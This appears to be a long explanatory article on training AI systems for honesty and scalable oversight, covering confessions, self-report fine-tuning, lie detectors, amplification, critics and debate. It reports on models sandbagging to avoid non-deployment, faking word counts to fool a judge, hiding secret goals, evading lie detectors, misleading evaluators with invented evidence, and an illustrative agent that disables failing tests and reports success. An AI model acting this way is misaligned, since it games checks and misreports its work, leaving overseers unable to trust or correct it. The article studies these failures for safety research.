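3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, and says whether the answer followed each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls.
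4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis is accurate, and the uncertainties are all there.
5. The developers use this score to train only the confession. It has no effect on the reward for the original answer.

In confession training, a model that cheats on a programming test keeps its reward for passing and can earn a second reward by admitting that it cheated. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can report itself. If admitting to cheating reduced the reward for the answer, the model would have a reason to hide it.

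The judge that scores confessions is itself a model, and a false confession can fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty may still be the easiest way to earn the reward. They imagine a programming task where the model has a 10% chance of finding a solution and a 50% chance of tricking the reward model, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If denying the cheating would also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, the model does better to admit it as long as the judge would verify an honest admission more often than that. With a verification rate of 90%, for example, honesty would have an expected reward of 0.9 and denial 0.5.

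They expect honest admissions to do better because a model that cheated on purpose can show how it did so. Checking one fault the model pointed out is also easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. More flagrant cheating should be easier to prove.

This argument seems less convincing when misconduct leaves little evidence. A judge who doesn't know about the investment fund's risks may nearly always accept a model's claim that its description of the fund was balanced. An admission would have to persuade the same judge that the missing information mattered. The judge must also reject false admissions, or the model may learn to confess to things it didn't do.

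### Tricking a weak judge

OpenAI tested the argument by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. The tasks set word limits for each sentence. One asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence, and the judge often accepted the number, whatever the real count was. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting answers that broke the limits.

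The confessions became more accurate even though the same weak judge scored them. By the end, the model admitted to nearly 100% of its violations. In the chef example, it reported that it had labelled the sentences with the required counts but had not met them.

This is good evidence that a judge too weak to supervise the answers can still be strong enough to supervise confessions about them. But word counts are a favourable case for confessions, because a count has a clear right answer and even a judge that counts badly can check a single sentence that the model has flagged as wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether the method would work for a misleading summary that the judge lacks the knowledge to criticise.

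### How often confessions fail

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating, inventing facts and ignoring instructions. The company reports an average probability of 4.4% that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. By that description, 4.4% is a share of all responses, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would therefore have failed to confess 22% of its violations if it misbehaved in 20% of responses, but only about 7% if it misbehaved in 60%.

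In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference to the confessions when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the untrained model's confessions more often expressed uncertainty about whether it had done anything wrong, while the trained model's more often listed the misbehaviour as a failure to follow instructions.

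The results were worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The test included a warning that the model's developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After confession training, the model was less likely to make a full admission. Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions and found that the model usually admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%.

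They describe these as borderline cases. A developer might be less forgiving, because the reason for the wrong answers is the most important thing to know. A confession that covers the errors but omits the motive resembles paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements.

Almost all the failed confessions that OpenAI examined came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. These confessions may be honest in that they state what the model believes, but the developer still doesn't learn of the fault. If models are confused more often on difficult work, confessions will be least reliable on the tasks that people most need help checking.

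A model may also answer every question in a confession report honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. For this reason, Barak and colleagues see confessions as a complement to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the model's written reasoning. Confessions also worked when the model hadn't written any reasoning.

The method needs no labels showing whether each answer really complied, so developers could add confessions to all of a model's reinforcement learning, not only to special tests of honesty. But OpenAI's experiments were small, and a confession reports bad behaviour without preventing it.

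### Was the model lying to begin with?

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that OpenAI's results show an improvement in honesty. He argues that researchers need a baseline model that lies when asked what it did in order to test whether training makes a model more honest. OpenAI's tests provoked misbehaviour in the original answers, but didn't clearly give the model a reason to lie about it afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training.

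Confessions can improve without the model becoming more honest. Someone who fills in an expense report more carefully will disclose more mistakes, even if she was never trying to hide any. Marks suspects that the training similarly made the model more thorough.

The confessions paper accepts much of this. The researchers hadn't chosen the tests to produce dishonest confessions, and when they checked the model from before the training, they found no cases in which it had intentionally left something out. Their training judge also seemed to score longer confessions higher. A longer report might mention more faults by accident, and on some tests the trained model confessed slightly more often to things it hadn't done.

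They still think the confessions improved in a useful way. The judge they used in testing had different instructions from the one in training, and it checked for the specific misbehaviour each test was meant to provoke. This makes it less likely that the model only learned what the training judge rewarded.

Their best reply is the word-count experiment, in which the model learned to deceive a judge without being asked to, yet its confessions still improved. But they hadn't run the same experiment without confession training. One of them expected confession accuracy to stay flat in that case, while Marks thought it might still rise, because a model that learns to cheat may also get better at recognising cheating. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the confession reward.

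Marks's objection allows that honesty training can work. His own group trained a model to correct its lies, which raised its average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52% across five settings that differed from the training. In three of these settings, the researchers had first trained the model to lie about something else. The group also tried giving the model a separate space reserved for honest statements, much like a confession. This worked no better than training the model's ordinary answers to be more honest and then using the reserved space.

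### Learning to admit mistakes

In another study, the baseline model did lie when asked. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) introduced self-report fine-tuning in *Spilling the Beans*, which teaches a model to admit simple factual errors. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong one. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations.

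The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal. In one, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside email address. In another, it acted as a tutor and tried to get a suspicious link to the user. The prompt included an instruction to keep the goal confidential. After each task, the researchers asked the model whether it had any hidden goals.

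The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted it, and made a false admission at most 1% of the time in comparison tasks with no secret goal. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0 for the original model. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the secret goal's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

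That is a large effect for such simple training, and it persisted when the prompt gave the model an innocent cover story. The model was less forthcoming when asked whether its behaviour was harmful. Li and colleagues suggest this was partly because some of the goals, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful.

The secret goals were instructions in the prompt, so the model could report them whether or not it had carried them out. Reporting a goal picked up in training would be harder, because the model may have no description of it. The result shows that a little training can overcome an instruction to keep a secret, but it is weaker evidence about whether a model can report a motive it was never given in words.

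Self-report fine-tuning also has a serious drawback. Li and colleagues deliberately lowered the model's accuracy by training it on wrong answers as well as on the admissions that follow them. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li measured the damage on held-out questions that GPT-4.1 normally answers correctly, and a model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong.

They tried to avoid this by training on mistakes that GPT-4.1 already made, which they called on-policy data. For comparison, they trained another model in the same way on off-policy data, which consisted of wrong answers that GPT-4.1 never gave on its own. The model trained on off-policy data got 48% of the held-out questions wrong, while the one trained on on-policy data got 11% wrong. The original GPT-4.1 got 9% wrong in the same results, although their summary puts its error rate at essentially zero.

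The on-policy version kept most of its accuracy but lost much of the honesty. In one test, the researchers prompted each model to defend an answer and conceal any mistake, then asked it whether the answer was truthful. The score was the rate at which the model called wrong answers untruthful minus the rate at which it called right answers untruthful. The off-policy model scored 48 percentage points and the on-policy model scored 5, about the same as a model with no honesty training. The off-policy model was also much better at revealing secret goals.

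Chaurasia and colleagues tested two explanations for the difference, and their results supported neither. The first was that the model believed its own mistakes, so training it to disown them was not like correcting a lie. But on-policy training worked about equally well with mistakes the model gave often and with ones it gave only occasionally. The second was that on-policy training taught the model to disown only its own errors, but both models rejected 89% of wrong answers that came from elsewhere.

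Nobody knows why the damaging version transfers better. The results also come from one model with few repeated runs. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that self-report fine-tuning is suitable only for auditing. A developer could train a copy of a model this way and question it, but wouldn't want to release the copy to users who need correct answers.

### Training with a lie detector

Confessions and self-reports depend on what a model writes. Researchers can also look for signs of lying in its activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing text. Developers can build a lie detector by training a simple statistical model on activations from known honest and dishonest answers. Using the detector in training is risky because the language model might learn to fool it and keep lying.

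In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training can reward honesty without a check on every answer. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with an honest answer and a lie that contradicts information earlier in the conversation. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI app whether anything unusual has happened recently. The app's log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, but the dishonest answer is that everything was normal.

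Cundy and Gleave used reliable labels for 5% of the examples to train a lie detector. For the rest, they simulated reviewers who preferred lies unless the detector caught them. An honest answer scored 1 point, an undetected lie scored 2, and a detected lie scored −1. They used these scores to generate preferences between answers, then trained models on those preferences.

If the detector catches 70% of lies, a lie picked at random earns an average of 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 2 = −0.1 points, much less than telling the truth. But a model that learns which lies escape detection can earn 2 points every time. The danger depends on how easily the model can find those lies during training.

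The results fit this explanation. One training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and rewards the better ones, so the model has many chances to discover lies that the detector misses. With a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained this way lied in over 85% of their answers. With a detector that caught 95%, one such model lied in only 8%. Another algorithm, DPO, trains the model on fixed pairs of answers, so it can't try new ones. At realistic detection rates, models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time.

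How often the model lied also depended on the strength of the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of answers. A strong penalty brought lying close to zero, probably because the starting model was fairly honest. At the weakest settings, the model's lies became a repetitive formula that began "[Responding with caution]".

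Cundy and Gleave recommend little exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and detectors that catch more than 90% of lies. They also suggest checking for evasion with a separate monitor that is not used in training. Some of this advice may be hard to follow. They note that developers of reasoning models have been weakening the drift penalty. DPO, which doesn't let the model explore, also usually produces less capable models than methods that do.

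The evidence so far does not support the worry that larger models would be better at fooling detectors. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on models with up to 405 billion parameters. When detectors caught 99% of lies in the training data, the rate of undetected lying after training was 34% in the smallest Llama model and 14% in the largest. Larger models may have been better at exploiting the reward, but their activations also separated honest answers from lies more clearly.

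A bigger practical problem appeared when the detector's training data didn't match the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on other datasets and set them to catch 90% of lies in the new dataset. These detectors prevented undetected lies as well as detectors trained on matching data, but raised far more false alarms. They flagged between 3.7% and 14% of honest answers on a Llama model, compared with 0.3% for a matched detector, and between 43% and 67% on a Qwen model, compared with 1.9%.

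In the original method, a trusted reviewer checks every flagged answer. Out of 100,000 honest answers, the matching Llama detector would flag about 300 for review, and the worst mismatched detector would flag 14,000. Developers can skip the review by automatically rejecting every flagged answer, which worked almost as well when false alarms were rare. But with a mismatched detector, automatic rejection would penalize the model for honest answers.

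These experiments also used lies that someone could identify by reading the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that a monitor that read the text would do better than their detectors. Detectors would be more useful for lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text, but developers would need known examples of such lies to train them. If they trained on easier lies instead, the mismatched data would lead to false alarms, and without reliable labels they might not know which alarms were false.

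## How do amplification and recursive reward modelling extend human judgement?

Training a model on human approval encourages reward hacking when people can't judge its work reliably. Amplification and recursive reward modelling are meant to prevent this by having AI assistants help people judge the work.

### When approval rewards wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much models given ordinary training on human feedback can mislead evaluators. In one task, a model read a passage of several thousand words, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could write and run tests.

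For the reading task, the reward models imitated human judgements, either of similar arguments or of chatbot answers in general. There were too few human judgements of programs to build a similar reward model for code. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues instead rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

Training raised approval by 6 to 14.3 percentage points and barely changed how often the model was right. The evaluators' own accuracy fell.

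| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

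When the trained models argued for a wrong answer, they invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting themselves. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

The models were small and the time limits were short, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems. But a control experiment supports the explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model became more accurate and people missed its remaining mistakes far less often.

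Liang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in their shopping experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of the model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but paltering, empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common. *RLHS* (2025) attributes part of the problem to evaluators usually judging an answer before its consequences appear. It proposes simulating the consequences first, so that a shopper would rate the assistant after learning whether the product had the feature she wanted.

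*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator thinks the system did. If she praises a robot for grasping a ball that it never grasped, the developers would treat her praise as evidence that she wants the ball grasped, not that she wants what the robot actually did. This work is theoretical so far.

### Splitting a question into easier ones

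Iterated amplification gives the person help before she settles on an answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, write Amplify^H(X) for a system made up of a person, H, and several copies of a model, X. The training works like this:

1. The person receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help her answer it.
2. A copy of the model answers the subquestion. She can then ask more, taking the earlier answers into account.
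3. She combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.
5. The person moves on to new questions, with the improved model as her helper.

Suppose a coding agent reports, "All 40 tests pass, and the export feature is ready for release." The person has to answer the question "Does this report mislead its reader?", but the session log is too long for her to read. She asks copies of the model:

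- **What does the report claim?** That 40 tests pass and that the feature is ready.
- **Did 40 tests pass?** Yes, according to the log.
- **What will the reader conclude?** That the export feature works.
- **Does anything in the log count against that?** The agent disabled two tests that failed on large files.

She decides the report is misleading, although its test count is true. The model then learns to give this answer when it sees the report and the log. Once it can answer reliably, she can take on a harder question, such as whether a summary of 30 such reports misleads the company's board, and use "Does this report mislead its reader?" as one of her subquestions. The model's answers would be useless at the start of training, so she would have to begin with questions she could answer alone.

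If every question splits into five, four rounds of splitting produce 625 questions at the bottom. The person never has to manage all of them, because the model has already learned to answer the questions one level down. Christiano and colleagues hope the final model will approximate what an exponentially large team of copies of the person would do.

This works without a definition of "mislead" because the person's standard is implicit in the subquestions she asks and in her decision that the disabled tests matter. But if she never asks what a report leaves out, the model will learn to approve of reports that use true statements to mislead.

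### What the first experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. In another task, a rule sends each of 64 items to another, and the model must say where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. This task splits easily into smaller ones, because applying the rule 32 times is the same as applying it 16 times and then applying it 16 more times to the result.

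A hand-written program split questions in place of a person, and a second model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could consult the program less often. With amplification, the main model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did from correct answers, though the computation per question roughly doubled. The researchers consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The saving would matter a great deal if it carried over to real tasks, because human judgement is expensive.

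The experiments are good evidence that the training loop can be stable, even though the model learns from answers that earlier versions of itself helped to produce. They don't test human judgement, because a program that applies a rule 16 times and then another 16 times never has to decide whether an omission matters. Christiano and colleagues write that their results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

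### Helping people evaluate

In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people judge outputs. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggest starting with an assistant that people can train using ordinary feedback. This assistant helps people evaluate a more capable system, and developers train that system's reward model on the assisted judgements. The new system can then help people evaluate the next one.

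Leike and colleagues give the example of training an AI system to write fantasy novels. People would not want to read a whole novel for every score, so separate AI helpers could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop, and a person would score the novel using their reports. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the helpers first.

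In the original version of amplification, the model learns to reproduce an answer that the person and her helpers put together. In recursive reward modelling, the system can produce its answer by any method, and the person only has to judge the result. The system might find a way of writing clear, honest reports that no person would have thought of, or a way of misleading people that none of the helpers notice. The two methods overlap, and Leike and colleagues consider recursive reward modelling a form of iterated amplification.

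Recursive reward modelling assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. Its proponents accept that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but reply that people can ask for an explanation and check that. This works better for some answers than for others. If the question is whether an agent's report is misleading, "Yes, because the agent disabled two tests" is easy to check, but checking a "No" may require going through the whole log.

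The evaluation also has to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether a report mentions its failures only in a footnote, the system that writes the reports may learn to put them there. Leike and colleagues suggest that one AI system could propose how to divide an evaluation, and another could point out what the proposal leaves out.

They compare the method to logic. Let φ(x) mean that the person accepts output x. Ordinary reward modelling is like searching for an output that makes φ(x) true, or ∃x φ(x). If a helper can respond to the output with an objection y, the problem becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), or finding an output that the person would accept whatever the objection. Each further layer of helpers adds another "for all" or "there exists", which in theory lets the person supervise harder problems. A real helper raises only the objections it can find, so the analogy describes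 what ideal helpers could achieve.

### Critics

One of the simplest helpers is a critic, a model that points out flaws in an output to help a judge. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a critic on summaries that covered a single aspect of a text. Reviewers who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws, although many of the extra ones were minor.

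The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critic. This is a large improvement, but reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws.

A model may also be able to recognise a flaw without stating it. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to a question and chose between them in two ways. First, they kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to contain a flaw. Second, they had the model criticise both answers, asked a person how serious the valid criticisms were, and kept the answer with the less serious ones. If choosing by ratings gives better answers than choosing by criticisms, the ratings contain information that the model left out of its criticisms.

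The ratings did better for summaries and a logic puzzle, and the criticisms did better for addition and a reading test. For summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models became more capable. The gap isn't necessarily due to concealment, because, as Saunders and colleagues suggest, a model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries are often poor and lower its rating without having noticed any particular flaw. Either way, a low rating with no reason attached doesn't help a person who can't see what is wrong with an answer. A model could rate the description of the investment fund as poor without mentioning the missing risks.

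OpenAI went further with CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4 and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The team needed people to rank critiques of code, which is hard without knowing what is wrong with the code. They therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, record the bugs, and rank critiques with them in mind. Critics trained only on unmodified programs did much worse in automated tests.

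Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on programs with naturally occurring errors. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Contractors wrote more complete critiques with CriticGPT's help than alone. CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist than people did. Models that made more claims about a program tended to report more of these false bugs as well as catch more real ones.

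*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites CriticGPT as a mixed result, because teams of a person and CriticGPT didn't outperform CriticGPT alone. McAleese and colleagues describe these teams more favourably, because their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's but contained fewer invented bugs. The person therefore helped mainly by filtering out false claims. *Human-AI Complementarity* argues that getting better reasoning from human raters is fundamentally a problem of human-computer interaction.

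CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave ratings that low only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because people reviewed only the answers it flagged, and its critiques may have persuaded some reviewers of faults that weren't there.

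McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether a model trained on these assisted judgements would write better code, because the experiment would have been too expensive. They warn that critics may have consistent biases of their own, which could make training worse. They also describe critiques as only the first step of recursive reward modelling and don't know whether the later steps would work.

### Testing helpers against experts

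Researchers can use sandwiching to test whether help of this kind leads people to correct judgements. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as placing a model between laypeople and experts in ability. The laypeople use the model to answer questions they couldn't answer well alone, and researchers grade their answers against the experts'. For the investment fund, people without financial training would use a model to decide whether the description is misleading, and financial advisers would supply the ground truth. The comparison should also include the same laypeople without help and the model on its own.

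*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported an early version of this test, using multiple-choice exam questions and timed reading questions. Participants who simply chatted with an unreliable assistant did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. The CriticGPT result is less encouraging, because people working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone. People may have less to add as models improve, but the tasks differ too much to establish that.

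Sandwiching only works where experts know the answers, so it can't directly test supervision of systems that know more than any expert. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using finished research problems whose results came out after a model's training cutoff.

Another weakness, which researchers could fix now, is that the model in a sandwiching test has usually had no training to get wrong answers past the people judging it. The models in Wen and colleagues' study had learned to do roughly that. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of AI assistance, including those on splitting tasks and on debate between AI systems, haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Saunders and colleagues' study, which tested assistance on planted flaws, is an exception.

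### Questions that resist splitting

Amplification depends on factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small parts that someone can answer without knowing much about the rest. Christiano and colleagues defend it mainly by analogy with organisations, which often do things that no individual could. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than employees, because they have no office politics and can work one after another. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one.

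They illustrate this with a choice between two designs for a public transport system. A person could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risk, then divide cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. She would still have to decide how much disruption a faster service is worth, which would presumably be harder than estimating a maintenance bill.

The analogy with organisations is weak evidence, because colleagues share a lot of background knowledge and notice things that nobody asked them about. In the export example, one helper might see that the agent disabled a test while another reads that all 40 tests pass, and neither would see a problem. The person would discover the problem only by asking a question that connected the two observations.

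Some questions don't seem to get easier when they are divided. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change, which may lead to complex economic questions that in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. A report can also mislead as a whole even if every sentence is fair by itself, because the order and emphasis may leave the reader with a false belief.

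Bowkis and colleagues expect that some parts will still need difficult judgements, such as how much one experiment reveals about a system's safety. They think splitting a task remains useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often that is true in alignment research. They add that existing methods have no good way to recombine parts whose uncertainties are linked.

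### When small errors add up

Even a question that splits cleanly may have too many parts to answer reliably. If an answer depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each step is right 99% of the time independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the whole answer to be right 90% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

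Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in the task with the repeated rule. At each extra level of splitting, the combined system was slightly less accurate than the model one level down, because it needed several subanswers to be correct. Wrong answers also become training data, so the model can learn to repeat them.

Many questions don't require every step to be right. If three independent checks each have an 80% chance of spotting the disabled tests, all three will miss them only 0.8% of the time. But more checks also produce more false alarms. If a person runs 100 independent checks on an honest report and each has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a problem, there is a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. She would then need to recognise it as false, much as the contractors had to reject CriticGPT's invented bugs.

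Leike and colleagues say that whether errors accumulate is also an important open question for recursive reward modelling. If developers could keep the errors small, the argument for the method would resemble a proof by induction. People could check the first system themselves, and each system would then help them check the next. Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of models, or training some models to find and counteract mistakes, but they didn't test either idea. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and her helpers also inspect the model itself as it changes during training.

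Simple voting shows what such corrections could achieve. Suppose three copies of a model answer each of the 100 steps, and the person takes the majority answer. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 37% to about 97%. If one mistake in ten is shared by all three copies, the chance falls to about 88%. If the copies always make the same mistakes, it stays at 37%. Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they probably share many of their mistakes.

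## Why might debate favour the truth, and when does the argument fail?

In amplification, copies of a model help a person, but they may all miss the same flaw, and nothing rewards one copy for catching another's mistakes. Debate adds that reward. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can't judge directly.

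### The rules of the game

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may choose the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Alice and Bob can't both profit by agreeing to mislead the judge.

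After training, developers can use the opening answers without running a debate. They can also train a reward model to predict the judge's verdicts, so people need to judge only some of the debates.

Irving and colleagues' argument for debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training should push both debaters towards honest answers, since neither has to defend a false one. This would work even though nobody has defined honesty. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters for behaving honestly, but without a definition to hold them to, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies.

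A debate works by narrowing a large dispute to a small one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a program, which the judge has no time to read:

- **Alice** submits the code and claims that it works.
- **Bob** says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
- **Alice** traces the function step by step and gets the right value.
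- **Bob** says that one step calls a library function that doesn't behave as Alice claims.
- **Alice** cites the library's documentation.
- **Bob** says that the live system runs a different version of the library.

The judge can now look up the version number. Bob could have attacked any part of the code, so his choice of this part is some evidence that he had no better objection elsewhere.

The judge shouldn't stop as soon as the answer seems clear. In another example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at either point could have got the wrong answer. The debate should end when one side concedes that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind.

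Alice also loses if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule lets one line of argument stand in for all the others. Irving and colleagues tested its effect in a toy game about handwritten digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance, and 74.4% when it didn't.

### What a limited judge can check

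Irving and colleagues modelled the human judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual mathematical stand-in for "feasible". They gave the debaters unlimited computing power and asked which questions debate could settle if both sides played perfectly.

| Statements before the verdict | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
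|---|---|---|
| None | The judge can work it out alone | P |
| One, by Alice | Alice has a statement that satisfies the judge | NP |
| Two | Alice has a statement that survives every reply by Bob | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alice can answer every reply, and every reply to that, to the end | PSPACE |

With Alice as the only adviser, the judge can settle problems in NP, where a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. For example, Alice can show that a large number is not prime by giving two factors for the judge to multiply. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time. It includes perfect play in Go with a turn limit, and counting the primes in an enormous range.

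Counting primes shows how a second adviser helps. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six.

1. Alice must say how many lie in each half of the range. She says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15.
2. Bob knows that the first number is right, so he challenges the second.
3. Alice says that one lies between 8 and 11 and two between 12 and 15. Bob challenges the two.
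4. Alice says that one is 12 or 13 and the other is 14 or 15. Bob challenges the last pair.
5. Alice has to name a prime, and says 15. The judge divides it by 3.

The judge has done some addition and checked one number. For a range of a billion numbers, the game would need only about 30 halvings. If Alice's total is false, her subtotal for at least one of the two halves must be false too, so Bob always has something to challenge. If her total is true and she goes on telling the truth, Bob cannot win.

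The proof for PSPACE uses the same idea. Suppose Alice claims that a program with limited memory will output "yes" after a trillion steps. She states what its memory contains halfway through. If her claim is false, she has misdescribed either the first half of the run or the second, and Bob says which half is wrong. After about 40 rounds of this, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Alice's moves have the form "there is a midpoint" and Bob's have the form "for either half", so the whole debate can be written as a formula ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), where q is the question and H is the judge. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form.

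Computer scientists have known since about 1990 that a judge can also reach PSPACE with one untrusted adviser by asking it carefully designed random questions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, explain why the second adviser is still needed. The one-adviser result requires a precise mathematical description of the procedure being checked, so it fails if the procedure consults a "black box" that can only be asked for answers. Human judgement is such a black box, because nobody can write down the code for it, but competition between two advisers still works when the procedure consults one.

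In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation. The other, Bob, points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that one. For a computation of a trillion operations, the judge reads about 40 bits to find the operation and three more to check it. For a question a million bits long, they put the figure at around 20 bits, which is roughly the minimum for any question that depends on its whole input.

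All these results assume that Bob can always find the false half, however much computation that takes, and that the judge gets the last step right. Irving and colleagues doubted both assumptions in practice. They worried that training might be unstable, because two debaters that had become honest could forget how to spot lies, and one could then start lying again. They also worried about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because one already agrees with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, then to refute it Bob may need premises that the judge rejects.

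### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting game, Bob recomputed each half of the range. A real AI system couldn't do this for an enormous range, and a dishonest opponent can exploit that. Alice breaks a false claim into many parts so that both debaters know one part is wrong but neither can tell which. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Beth Barnes described it in 2020 after it had appeared in experiments.

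Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with factoring. In their example, a number x is the product of two secret primes, each 300 digits long. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none of them contains a factor of x. Bob knows she is wrong, but he has to choose a range to challenge, and Alice then divides that range into ten more. If he guesses, he has about one chance in ten each time, and he would have to be right about 300 times in a row.

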